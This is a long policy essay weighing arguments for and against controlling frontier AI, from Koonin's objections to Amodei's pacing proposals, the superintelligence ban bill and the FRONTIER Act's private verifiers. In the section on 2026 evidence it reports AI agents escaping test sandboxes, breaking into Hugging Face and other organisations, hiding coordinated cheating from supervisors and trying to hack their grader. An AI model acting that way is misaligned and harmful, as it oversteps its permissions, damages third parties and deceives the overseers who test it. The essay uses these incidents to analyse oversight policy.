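Self-interest leads countries to keep agreements when compliance requires little sacrifice and break them when it requires more. Koonin cites the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, which achieved far less than they aimed for. Limits on AI would be harder to sustain, because a country that accepted them could lose military power as well as income. He also expects a treaty to restrain mainly the countries that worry him least, because outsiders could see whether a democracy with open research was complying, while an authoritarian state could cheat in secret.

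The same principle can favour restraint when a country expects to be safer without a technology, as with the American decision on biological weapons. If others can copy a model in seconds, as Koonin says, the country that builds the most capable one may be equipping its rivals. That gives it a selfish reason to hold back, or at least to guard the weights closely. Biological weapons are an imperfect parallel, because they had no commercial market and advanced AI has an enormous one. Still, a government that thought it might lose control of an AI system would have more reason to hold back than one that saw only a military advantage. Koonin notes that Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper, uses the history of nuclear arms control to argue for a US-China détente built on limits to AI.

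The third difficulty, the beneficial applications problem, concerns domestic politics. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons lost a means of mass destruction, but Koonin argues that those that gave up AI development would lose better cancer diagnoses, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields, so doctors, farmers and software developers would all oppose the policy. He answers the objection that many Americans already want AI restrained by saying that they mostly dislike how companies use it, not that the United States develops it. That may be true of most critics, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before Congress, is aimed at development itself.

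This problem is most serious for a ban on all AI. Some of the benefits Koonin lists, such as better reading of medical scans and better weather forecasts, don't obviously depend on each new frontier model. A ban on only the most capable general-purpose systems would leave existing medical tools in place. It would still give up future benefits, but people campaign less hard for treatments that don't exist yet.

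### What Koonin would still do

Koonin does not conclude that governments should leave AI development alone. He recommends:

- Domestic transparency: frontier developers would keep detailed records of capabilities, safety evaluations, incidents and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and give a government body confidential access to them.
- Resilience: governments would protect critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, learn to detect and counter hostile systems, and help secure model weights and supply chains.
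- American leadership: the United States would try to stay at the frontier, on the grounds that developers in democracies are more accountable.
- Narrow agreements: countries would negotiate limits on uses such as lethal weapons without meaningful human control, AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, and attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons.
- Interpretability research: public money would support work on what happens inside AI models, which could eventually make oversight easier.

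Some of these measures face the same problems Koonin raises about broader controls. He doubts that officials could supervise AI companies as they supervise banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its weights. Yet his transparency proposal borrows from bank supervision, including the power to require a company to reduce a risk before it becomes a public crisis. Companies could also move abroad to escape that power. Koonin can reply that a light duty gives them little reason to leave, and that he claims only to make domestic companies accountable. Both replies are reasonable, but a defender of somewhat stricter rules could also use them.

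Narrow agreements have a different weakness, which is that they can still be hard to verify. Koonin points to the screening of DNA orders as a model. To the extent that screening works, it works because a customer needs a company to make a physical product. An agreement not to train AI systems that design pathogens has no such checkpoint, and by Koonin's own account, outsiders couldn't distinguish the forbidden training from ordinary work in biology. Countries might still sign and mostly comply, because they would give up little of value. So narrow agreements reduce the problems of self-interest and lost beneficial applications much more than the problem of verification.

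Koonin's wish for American leadership raises the same difficulty as McGinnis's friendly AI programme. He says a credit card and a cloud account are enough to build capable AI, but also that it matters enormously who is at the frontier. Both can be true if capable models are easy to build and the most advanced are not. But then governments have a better chance of controlling the most advanced models than any others.

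### Stopping, slowing and shaping

People who say that a government can't ban a technology may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. They may mean that nobody can stop the technology forever, that nobody can slow it, or that nobody can influence who develops it, how safely, and for what purposes.

Joy's critics make a good case that nobody could stop AI forever. A permanent worldwide ban would fail if one capable government or company held out, and each critic gives reasons to expect that one would. Kurzweil points to the many projects that feed into a technology, McGinnis to its military value, and Koonin to how easily it can be copied and how broad its benefits are.

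An imperfect ban can still be useful. Laws against burglary are worthwhile even though burglaries continue, because each burglary they prevent spares someone a loss. A ban on something that could destroy a civilisation is different, because a single violation might be enough. If imperfect, such a ban mainly gains time, and its value depends on how people use that time.

These authors all assume that regulation can slow technology, and none of them shows that governments can't slow AI. Kurzweil complained in 2003 that medical regulation slowed innovation at every stage, and that one death in a gene therapy trial could temporarily halt the whole field. McGinnis warned against regulations that would slow AI development. Koonin calls it "strategic abdication" to adopt rules that slow Western developers without equally slowing others, which would make no sense if the rules had no effect.

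Opponents of a ban fear that a slowdown would hold back researchers working on defences but not terrorists, or that American companies would lose ground to Chinese ones. This position is coherent, but it depends on how fast those who carried on could advance without those who had stopped. If terrorists or Chinese companies relied on American research, chips or published models, restraint in the United States would slow them too.

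The distinction matters most for a moratorium, which only has to slow the work long enough to achieve something. Two items on Koonin's own agenda, interpretability research and the protection of infrastructure, take years and could use the extra time. He would object that a pause would make the United States lose its lead. But showing that a permanent ban would fail doesn't settle whether the extra time is worth that loss.

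All three critics recommend shaping how a technology develops. Kurzweil wanted regulators and technical safeguards, and McGinnis wanted public money to steer research towards safer systems. Koonin says explicitly that policy should shape AI development and not try to prevent it. Their work is therefore no argument against the disclosure and incident reporting that California and New York require. Koonin would go further than those laws by giving officials access to internal records and some power to demand changes.

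Koonin rejects licensing, which requires approval before release, because it "implies the ability to stop something". But a government may be able to stop a particular company from releasing a particular model in its territory, even if it can't keep the same capability from appearing elsewhere. Licensing could then reduce risk, as long as companies would rather comply than move abroad and no foreign or open-weight model soon offered the same capability.

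## The case for public control of advanced AI

Even if a government can hold back a particular company's model, it needs a reason to overrule the company. Developers have reputations to protect and know more about their models than officials do, but people who favour public control argue that even a careful, well-informed developer will take more risk than is good for everyone else. They say the developer wouldn't suffer all the harm from a catastrophe, and no court could make it pay full compensation afterwards. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and some harms can't be reversed.

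### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a company sells access to a model, it cares about the price, and the customer cares about what the model can do. If the model later helps someone spread a disease, most of the victims will never have dealt with the company or the customer. Neither the company nor the customer has a financial reason to count the victims' losses, so the company spends less on safety than it would if it had to pay for those losses.

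Developers have a reason for care that the owner of a polluting factory may lack, because a pandemic could kill their executives too. But an executive who thinks only of himself might still accept a gamble that the public would refuse. He weighs the danger to his own life and family against a chance of great wealth, while the public has millions of lives at stake.

Benefits can be externalities too. A company whose model helps cure a disease collects only part of what the cure is worth, which is a reason to think that companies build useful AI too slowly. So externalities don't show that AI development as a whole is too fast. They make a better case for requiring safeguards, since the benefits to outsiders don't justify weaker safeguards.

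### Why liability deters too little

The usual remedy for an externality of this kind is liability, but liability deters a company less when the harm exceeds its assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 trillion divided by 1,000, or $10 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it would be well worth the cost to society.

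The calculation is different for the owners because they can lose at most $100 billion. Their expected loss is $100 million, and the safeguard reduces it by $50 million. Since the safeguard costs $1 billion, they would refuse to pay for it even if they were certain that a court would hold them liable for every dollar of damage. It would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $2 trillion.

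If the worst possible accident cost $80 billion, the developer could pay in full, so halving the risk would be worth $40 million both to the owners and to society. Liability can therefore work well for ordinary accidents and still fail for catastrophes.

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, but insurers also have limited assets and would cap their coverage. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The damages would account for the disaster that didn't happen, and the company would still have money to pay them. This would improve deterrence, but a smaller accident would have to come first. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has seen, which is much the same judgment that opponents of regulation think officials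 can't make.

### Competition and irreversible harm

Suppose two developers would both like to spend three more months testing their models. If only one does, the other reaches the market first and wins its customers. Each may therefore skip the extra testing, although both would prefer a rule that made them wait.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that some ways for companies to coordinate a slowdown are legally difficult and would need government support.

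Anthropic's conduct is partial evidence for this. It postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment (how well it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on later models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. A company can evidently slow down a little by itself, but the gap between the two waiting periods is what one would expect if Anthropic feared going much further alone.

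Amodei also thinks competition can make companies safer. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to lead by example, which causes others to race as well.

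The argument from irreversibility is that too much caution is easier to correct than too little. If a government delays a model that turns out to be safe, the developer can release it later. But if a developer releases a dangerous model's weights, or loses control of the model, the mistake may be impossible to undo. This difference is a reason to wait when people expect to learn more soon.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The case for waiting therefore depends on how bad and how likely the catastrophe is, and on whether delay would make it less likely. The case is most persuasive for a disaster that could end civilisation, because the survivors of a smaller one could still develop cures.

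### The evidence from 2026

Supporters of public control most often cite an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

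More than a thousand agents searched for the answers to an assignment that OpenAI had given them. They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the grader, the system that scored their work.

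Other developers had similar, less severe failures. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error gave the model internet access during testing.

These incidents support the argument from externalities, since the organisations the models broke into had no part in the tests. They also happened during testing, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late. And because they happened at three companies, one firm's carelessness can't explain them all.

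They are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that capabilities will keep rising quickly and that developers won't correct the behaviour in time.

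A follower of Wildavsky could even count the incidents as successes for trial and error, since the errors were survivable, the companies disclosed them, and everyone can now learn from them. But developers need time to apply the lessons before they build something more capable, and they may be getting less of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly for this reason. If this delegation went far enough, a model could design and build its successor without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that the outcome isn't inevitable.

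### Amodei's proposals, from testing to speed limits

Amodei published three policy essays in 2026, asking for more in each than in the last. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay, begins by accepting the sceptics' point about how little was known. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He thinks that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter could easily take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, including those in California and New York, to gather evidence for better-targeted rules.

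By June he believed that the risks had become definite enough for binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a threat frontier models could pose to cybersecurity. He proposed to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers:

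- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of the AI system
- automated research that could accelerate the other three

The government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This is close to licensing, except that a developer could release a model unless the government found a reason to stop it. Amodei added that AI might later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and might then require stronger measures.

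The June plan mainly addressed whether a model was safe to release. In September, Amodei turned to how fast companies should build new ones. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now argued that researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This explains what a slowdown could achieve, though the benefit depends on whether alignment researchers use the time well.

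He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify them. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. A statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, had already appeared in July, as the software developer Simon Willison noted.

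The third essay, published on 30 November, turns these ideas into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Three of them go well beyond the June plan:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
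- They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares this wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.
- The law could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose capabilities had passed set limits, unless its safety and security measures had improved to match.

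Amodei would also keep existing liability and let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. A company that followed every rule could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care, whereas the Illinois bill would protect developers from many lawsuits once they had published a safety protocol. Combining liability with regulation also accounts for companies' limited assets, since liability can handle the harms a company could pay for and regulation can handle the ones it couldn't.

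Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the first three principles would force a reluctant company to change. A developer could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. The major developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests would add little unless a bad result had consequences. And companies that have let in outside evaluators haven't shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. These objections apply to weak versions of Amodei's rules, and the power to block a model would address some of them if officials were willing to use it.

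Amodei is also an interested party. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic, where he is chief executive, was winning the race he wanted to slow.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was operating and had set rules for reviewing models.

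After the pause, companies would need federal authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. A company that broke the law could lose its assets and its right to exist, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

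The two men's plans overlap less than their shared language about slowing down suggests.

| Proposal | Stage it covers | Main requirements | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Mainly release | Outside tests for four dangers | Release of models with unacceptable risks |
| Amodei, September | Development | Embedded evaluators; coordinated limits on pace | Progress faster than the agreed limits |
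| Amodei, November | Training, internal use and release | Risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators, a 60 to 90 day wait | Training or deployment that outpaces safeguards |
| Sanders and Casar | Development onwards | Federal authorisation and approval | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced development until rules exist |

The scope of a permanent ban depends heavily on its definition, and the sponsors have described theirs in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued when they announced the bill, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The announcement reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains".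 Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity.

The difference matters because current models already match people at a broad range of tasks but not at most of what people do. Under the first wording, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that a company was already selling superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the related objection that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. Better drafting could fix part of this. But the sponsors want to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it, so they have to draw the line below it, and any such line will catch some systems that would have been harmless.

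Some people in the industry have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would only encourage superintelligence. The bill was still in committee in early November.

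Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Casar responded to the November essay by repeating that the law must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

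They disagree partly about other countries and partly about whether anyone can make superintelligence safe. To separate these disagreements, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his objection to the ban is mostly about China. If he wouldn't, he needs to show that companies can control such systems, which is harder to accept without evidence after the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere.

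### Whether AI is a normal technology

All of these proposals assume that a catastrophe is a real possibility and that it could come too soon for ordinary adaptation. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity as a "normal" technology, and they expect AI to matter as much and spread at a similar speed.

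One argument distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the widespread use of those products. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work. Hospitals, banks and power companies are even slower to adopt AI for critical tasks, since mistakes can cause serious harm and existing law often requires evidence of safety. On this view, a sudden jump in what models can do wouldn't produce a sudden jump in their effects, and institutions would have time to adjust.

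Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power. People decide how much access an AI system has, and they can limit it with monitoring, audits and restricted permissions, as they do with other software and with employees. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience, including better defences and more information about AI's effects, and they oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands.

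Opponents of public control also dispute that competition always punishes caution. They point to driverless cars, where Waymo has outlasted less careful rivals such as Cruise. That is a fair counterexample, but a driverless car that hits someone damages its maker's reputation at once, while an AI developer that neglects a rare catastrophic risk may look as safe as its competitors for years.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some harms can occur before AI is widely adopted. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. Even if hospitals took 30 years to adopt AI, that would not delay an AI's escape from its developer's computers. AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt their own products, so the delays that protect the rest of the economy may not slow the automation of AI research.

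A sceptic can answer that OpenAI's isolation simply failed and that improving it is ordinary security work. The small amount of damage fits this view. But the same kind of failure occurred at three of the companies best equipped to prevent it, which is a reason to doubt that developers will do this work well without outside checks.

The two camps are closer on policy than their forecasts suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. They agreed that sufficiently general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed on the value of transparency, auditing and governments that can track what AI companies are doing.

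Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore counts heavily against a permanent ban, and somewhat less against a 60 to 90 day wait, which would do little harm if AI's effects take decades to arrive anyway. It hardly counts against embedded evaluators, who could measure how much AI is speeding up a company's research, one of the main facts the two sides disagree about.

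## The case for oversight without a central licensing agency

Researchers who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that someone outside the AI companies should check the companies' work. A federal agency that licensed every frontier model could do this, but the knowledge and capture objections are strongest against such an agency. Several writers have therefore proposed oversight that requires less of officials. They would have private bodies do the checking, regulate companies instead of individual models, or keep strong powers in reserve until the evidence justifies using them. A bipartisan bill in Congress combines parts of these ideas.

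### Certifiers that developers choose

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers could choose any authorised certifier. The certifier would check that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the law would protect certified developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of verifying compliance.

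Ball's scheme is mainly a response to the knowledge objection. He expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly, and thinks it a poor choice for political as well as practical reasons. With several certifiers, nobody has to identify the best standard in advance, because people can compare the results of different standards. Ball borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between systems that pursue a particular goal and systems that lay down a process. He likens his scheme to a constitution, which sets out how people resolve disputes but not who wins. In effect, he applies Wildavsky's trial and error to regulation itself. Voluntary entry also limits the harm a bad standard can do, since a developer that finds certification useless can stay out.

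The more developers fear lawsuits, the more likely they are to seek certification. Suppose a customer uses a model to defraud thousands of pensioners. The pensioners could sue the developer for careless safeguards only if it was uncertified. If courts seldom hold developers liable for what their customers do, few developers will want this protection. If courts often do, developers will seek certification, but the pensioners will lose their claim against the only defendant with money. Exchanging liability for certification benefits the public only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

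That is more likely for catastrophes than for fraud. Liability only weakly deters the largest disasters, so the public gives up little by waiving it for them. However, the protection covers only misuse by customers. No customer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so certification would not have shielded OpenAI from a lawsuit over it. A certifier could still have required better containment, and Ball's list of possible safeguards includes methods for controlling models. But a developer worried mainly about escapes would have less reason to join.

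### Private regulators that companies must hire

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes making private oversight compulsory. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, first published the idea in 2019. They identify two faults in current AI governance. The first is a technical deficit, because legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements. Governments therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies, which creates a democratic deficit, because private groups decide how much risk the public should bear in exchange for more efficiency or innovation.

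Their proposal divides the work between public and private bodies. A government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low accident rate for driverless cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which writes detailed requirements, monitors compliance and penalises violations. The government audits the regulators and sets rules to keep them honest and competing.

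Hadfield and Clark hope competition will produce better regulatory tools, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. A private regulator of banks, for example, might write software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems are performing. The same regulator could hold licences in many countries, so governments could share its services without first agreeing on one set of rules.

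Government audits are the main safeguard against lax regulators in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, and they work best when failures are frequent. If the banks a private regulator oversees approve too many fraudulent payments, officials can see it in the monthly figures. But a careless regulator of frontier models might go years without a catastrophe, just as a careful one would. Officials would then have to judge its methods instead of its results, which would require much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to spare them. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances, and rare catastrophes look like one of the harder cases.

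### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as entities. Their proposal is about whom to regulate, so either public or private examiners could do the checking. It addresses another part of the knowledge objection, that a law written around today's models will soon cover the wrong ones. Ball notes that developers already update their models almost weekly, and that future models may learn continuously. If they do, there might be no finished product to approve. A company changes more slowly than its models, and an examiner can look at its research practices and the models it uses only internally.

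The proposal also addresses the objection about cost. A spending threshold exempts start-ups, and a government can easily find the few firms above it without hiring many new staff.

The weakness of a spending threshold is that capabilities spread to smaller firms. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 percent a year while computing power also gets cheaper, so a capability costs roughly a tenth as much after 12 months. If a dangerous capability cost $1 billion to build this year, it would cost about $100 million next year and $10 million the year after, and firms well below the threshold could then afford it. Ball describes oversight of the frontier as a preview of what many other people will soon have, and he doesn't promise lasting control. The preview helps if the government uses the time to prepare.

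### Holding powers in reserve

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock's *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments avoid heavy rules now while building up the information and legal authority to act later. This answers the knowledge objection by postponing detailed rules until officials know more, and the cost objection by sparing developers rules that may prove pointless. Amodei's case against early binding rules supports the recommendation to avoid heavy rules now.

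Legislatures are slow, so a government that starts drafting a law only after it has clear evidence of danger may need many months to pass it. A policy of waiting for evidence is therefore hard to distinguish from doing nothing unless the government already has the legal powers to act, officials who can interpret what developers report, and a rule about what evidence would justify using those powers.

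Waiting also preserves the government's options only while it could still act on them, which for an open-weight model means before release.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private verifiers but not models. The bill places developers in three tiers, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

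| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year; report on risks from internal use |
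| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The upper tiers partly follow the entity-based approach, but they cover only developers that meet both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could close that gap.

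The annual auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, while the licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, how it would have problems corrected, and how its methods would keep pace with the technology. As in Hadfield and Clark's design, officials set the goal and approve methods that private bodies devise.

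The bill accepts precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected damage from catastrophes. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $500 billion in benefits and thinks it has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, and the damage may fall on people who don't receive the benefits. The verifier has to forecast benefits as well as dangers, and an optimistic forecast could excuse weak safeguards.

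Unlike Ball's scheme, the bill makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives them no protection from tort claims in return. It limits the verifiers' liability instead. If a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifiers only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

Section 8 gives the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. Breaking an order could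 cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the clause targets. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. The July text sets no delay for the clause but gives developers up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, so states might lose the power to enforce their framework rules before the federal ones applied. The clause also fits awkwardly with the reasoning behind private verification, which favors experiments by competing verifiers, because it would stop states from trying different approaches of their own.

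The sponsors may now drop much of this clause. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive. She had not published the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

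Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, so a reintroduced bill may look more like Trahan's revision than the July text.

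### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

Credit rating agencies are a warning for any scheme in which companies pay the people who check them. A bank that bundles mortgages into securities pays an agency to grade them, and it can switch to a competitor if it expects a better grade there. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics accused the agencies of competing for this business by giving top grades to securities that later failed.

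AI verifiers could face even more pressure than rating agencies. Only a few companies would fall into the bill's top tier, so losing one client might cost a verifier a large share of its income. Its judgments would also be harder to check. A rating agency grades thousands of bonds, and investors can eventually see how many defaulted. A verifier would assess a few models for disasters that may never happen, using a standard loose enough for honest experts to disagree, so outsiders would struggle to tell leniency from honest disagreement.

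Ball and Hadfield and Clark anticipate the problem. Ball says that his scheme includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and both proposals put government in charge of authorising and overseeing the private bodies. The FRONTIER Act is more specific:

- A verifier must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress an unwelcome one.
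- The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the first verifier's findings.
- A verifier loses its licence if models it approved fall below the standard, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report every year on whether verifiers are independent and numerous enough.

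The second assessment is probably the most useful of these, because it can expose a careless verifier before anyone is hurt. If one verifier approves a model and another finds that it gives detailed help with a biological weapon, officials have good evidence that the first did poor work. Revoking a licence is a serious threat only if officials discover failures this way, because a penalty imposed after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

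The bill does less to prevent financial conflicts of interest. It forbids developers from making an annual auditor's pay depend on the result, but it doesn't extend this ban to licensed verifiers and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. Even if it did, verifiers would still be tempted to go easy on developers to keep them as clients, which is the main problem. The July text lets a developer choose its verifier and doesn't stop it from replacing a strict one with a more lenient one. Commerce could reduce the temptation by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a common fund. This would reduce the price competition that Ball wants, but verifiers could still compete to develop better tests.

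Immunity from lawsuits removes another reason for verifiers to be careful. The best argument for immunity is that few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, and a small firm couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway. But that doesn't justify protecting a verifier that carelessly approved a model which then injured 60 people. A cap on damages would have kept some deterrence.

There may also be too few verifiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a shortage of qualified assessors could hold up developers as effectively as a ban. Scarcity would make leniency less likely, since a verifier with a queue of clients can easily replace one that leaves. Congress would like verifiers to be both plentiful and strict, but having more of them increases the pressure to be lenient. And if no suitable firm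 applied, the largest developers would have no duty to hire one, because that duty begins a year after Commerce first licenses a verifier able to take on a client.

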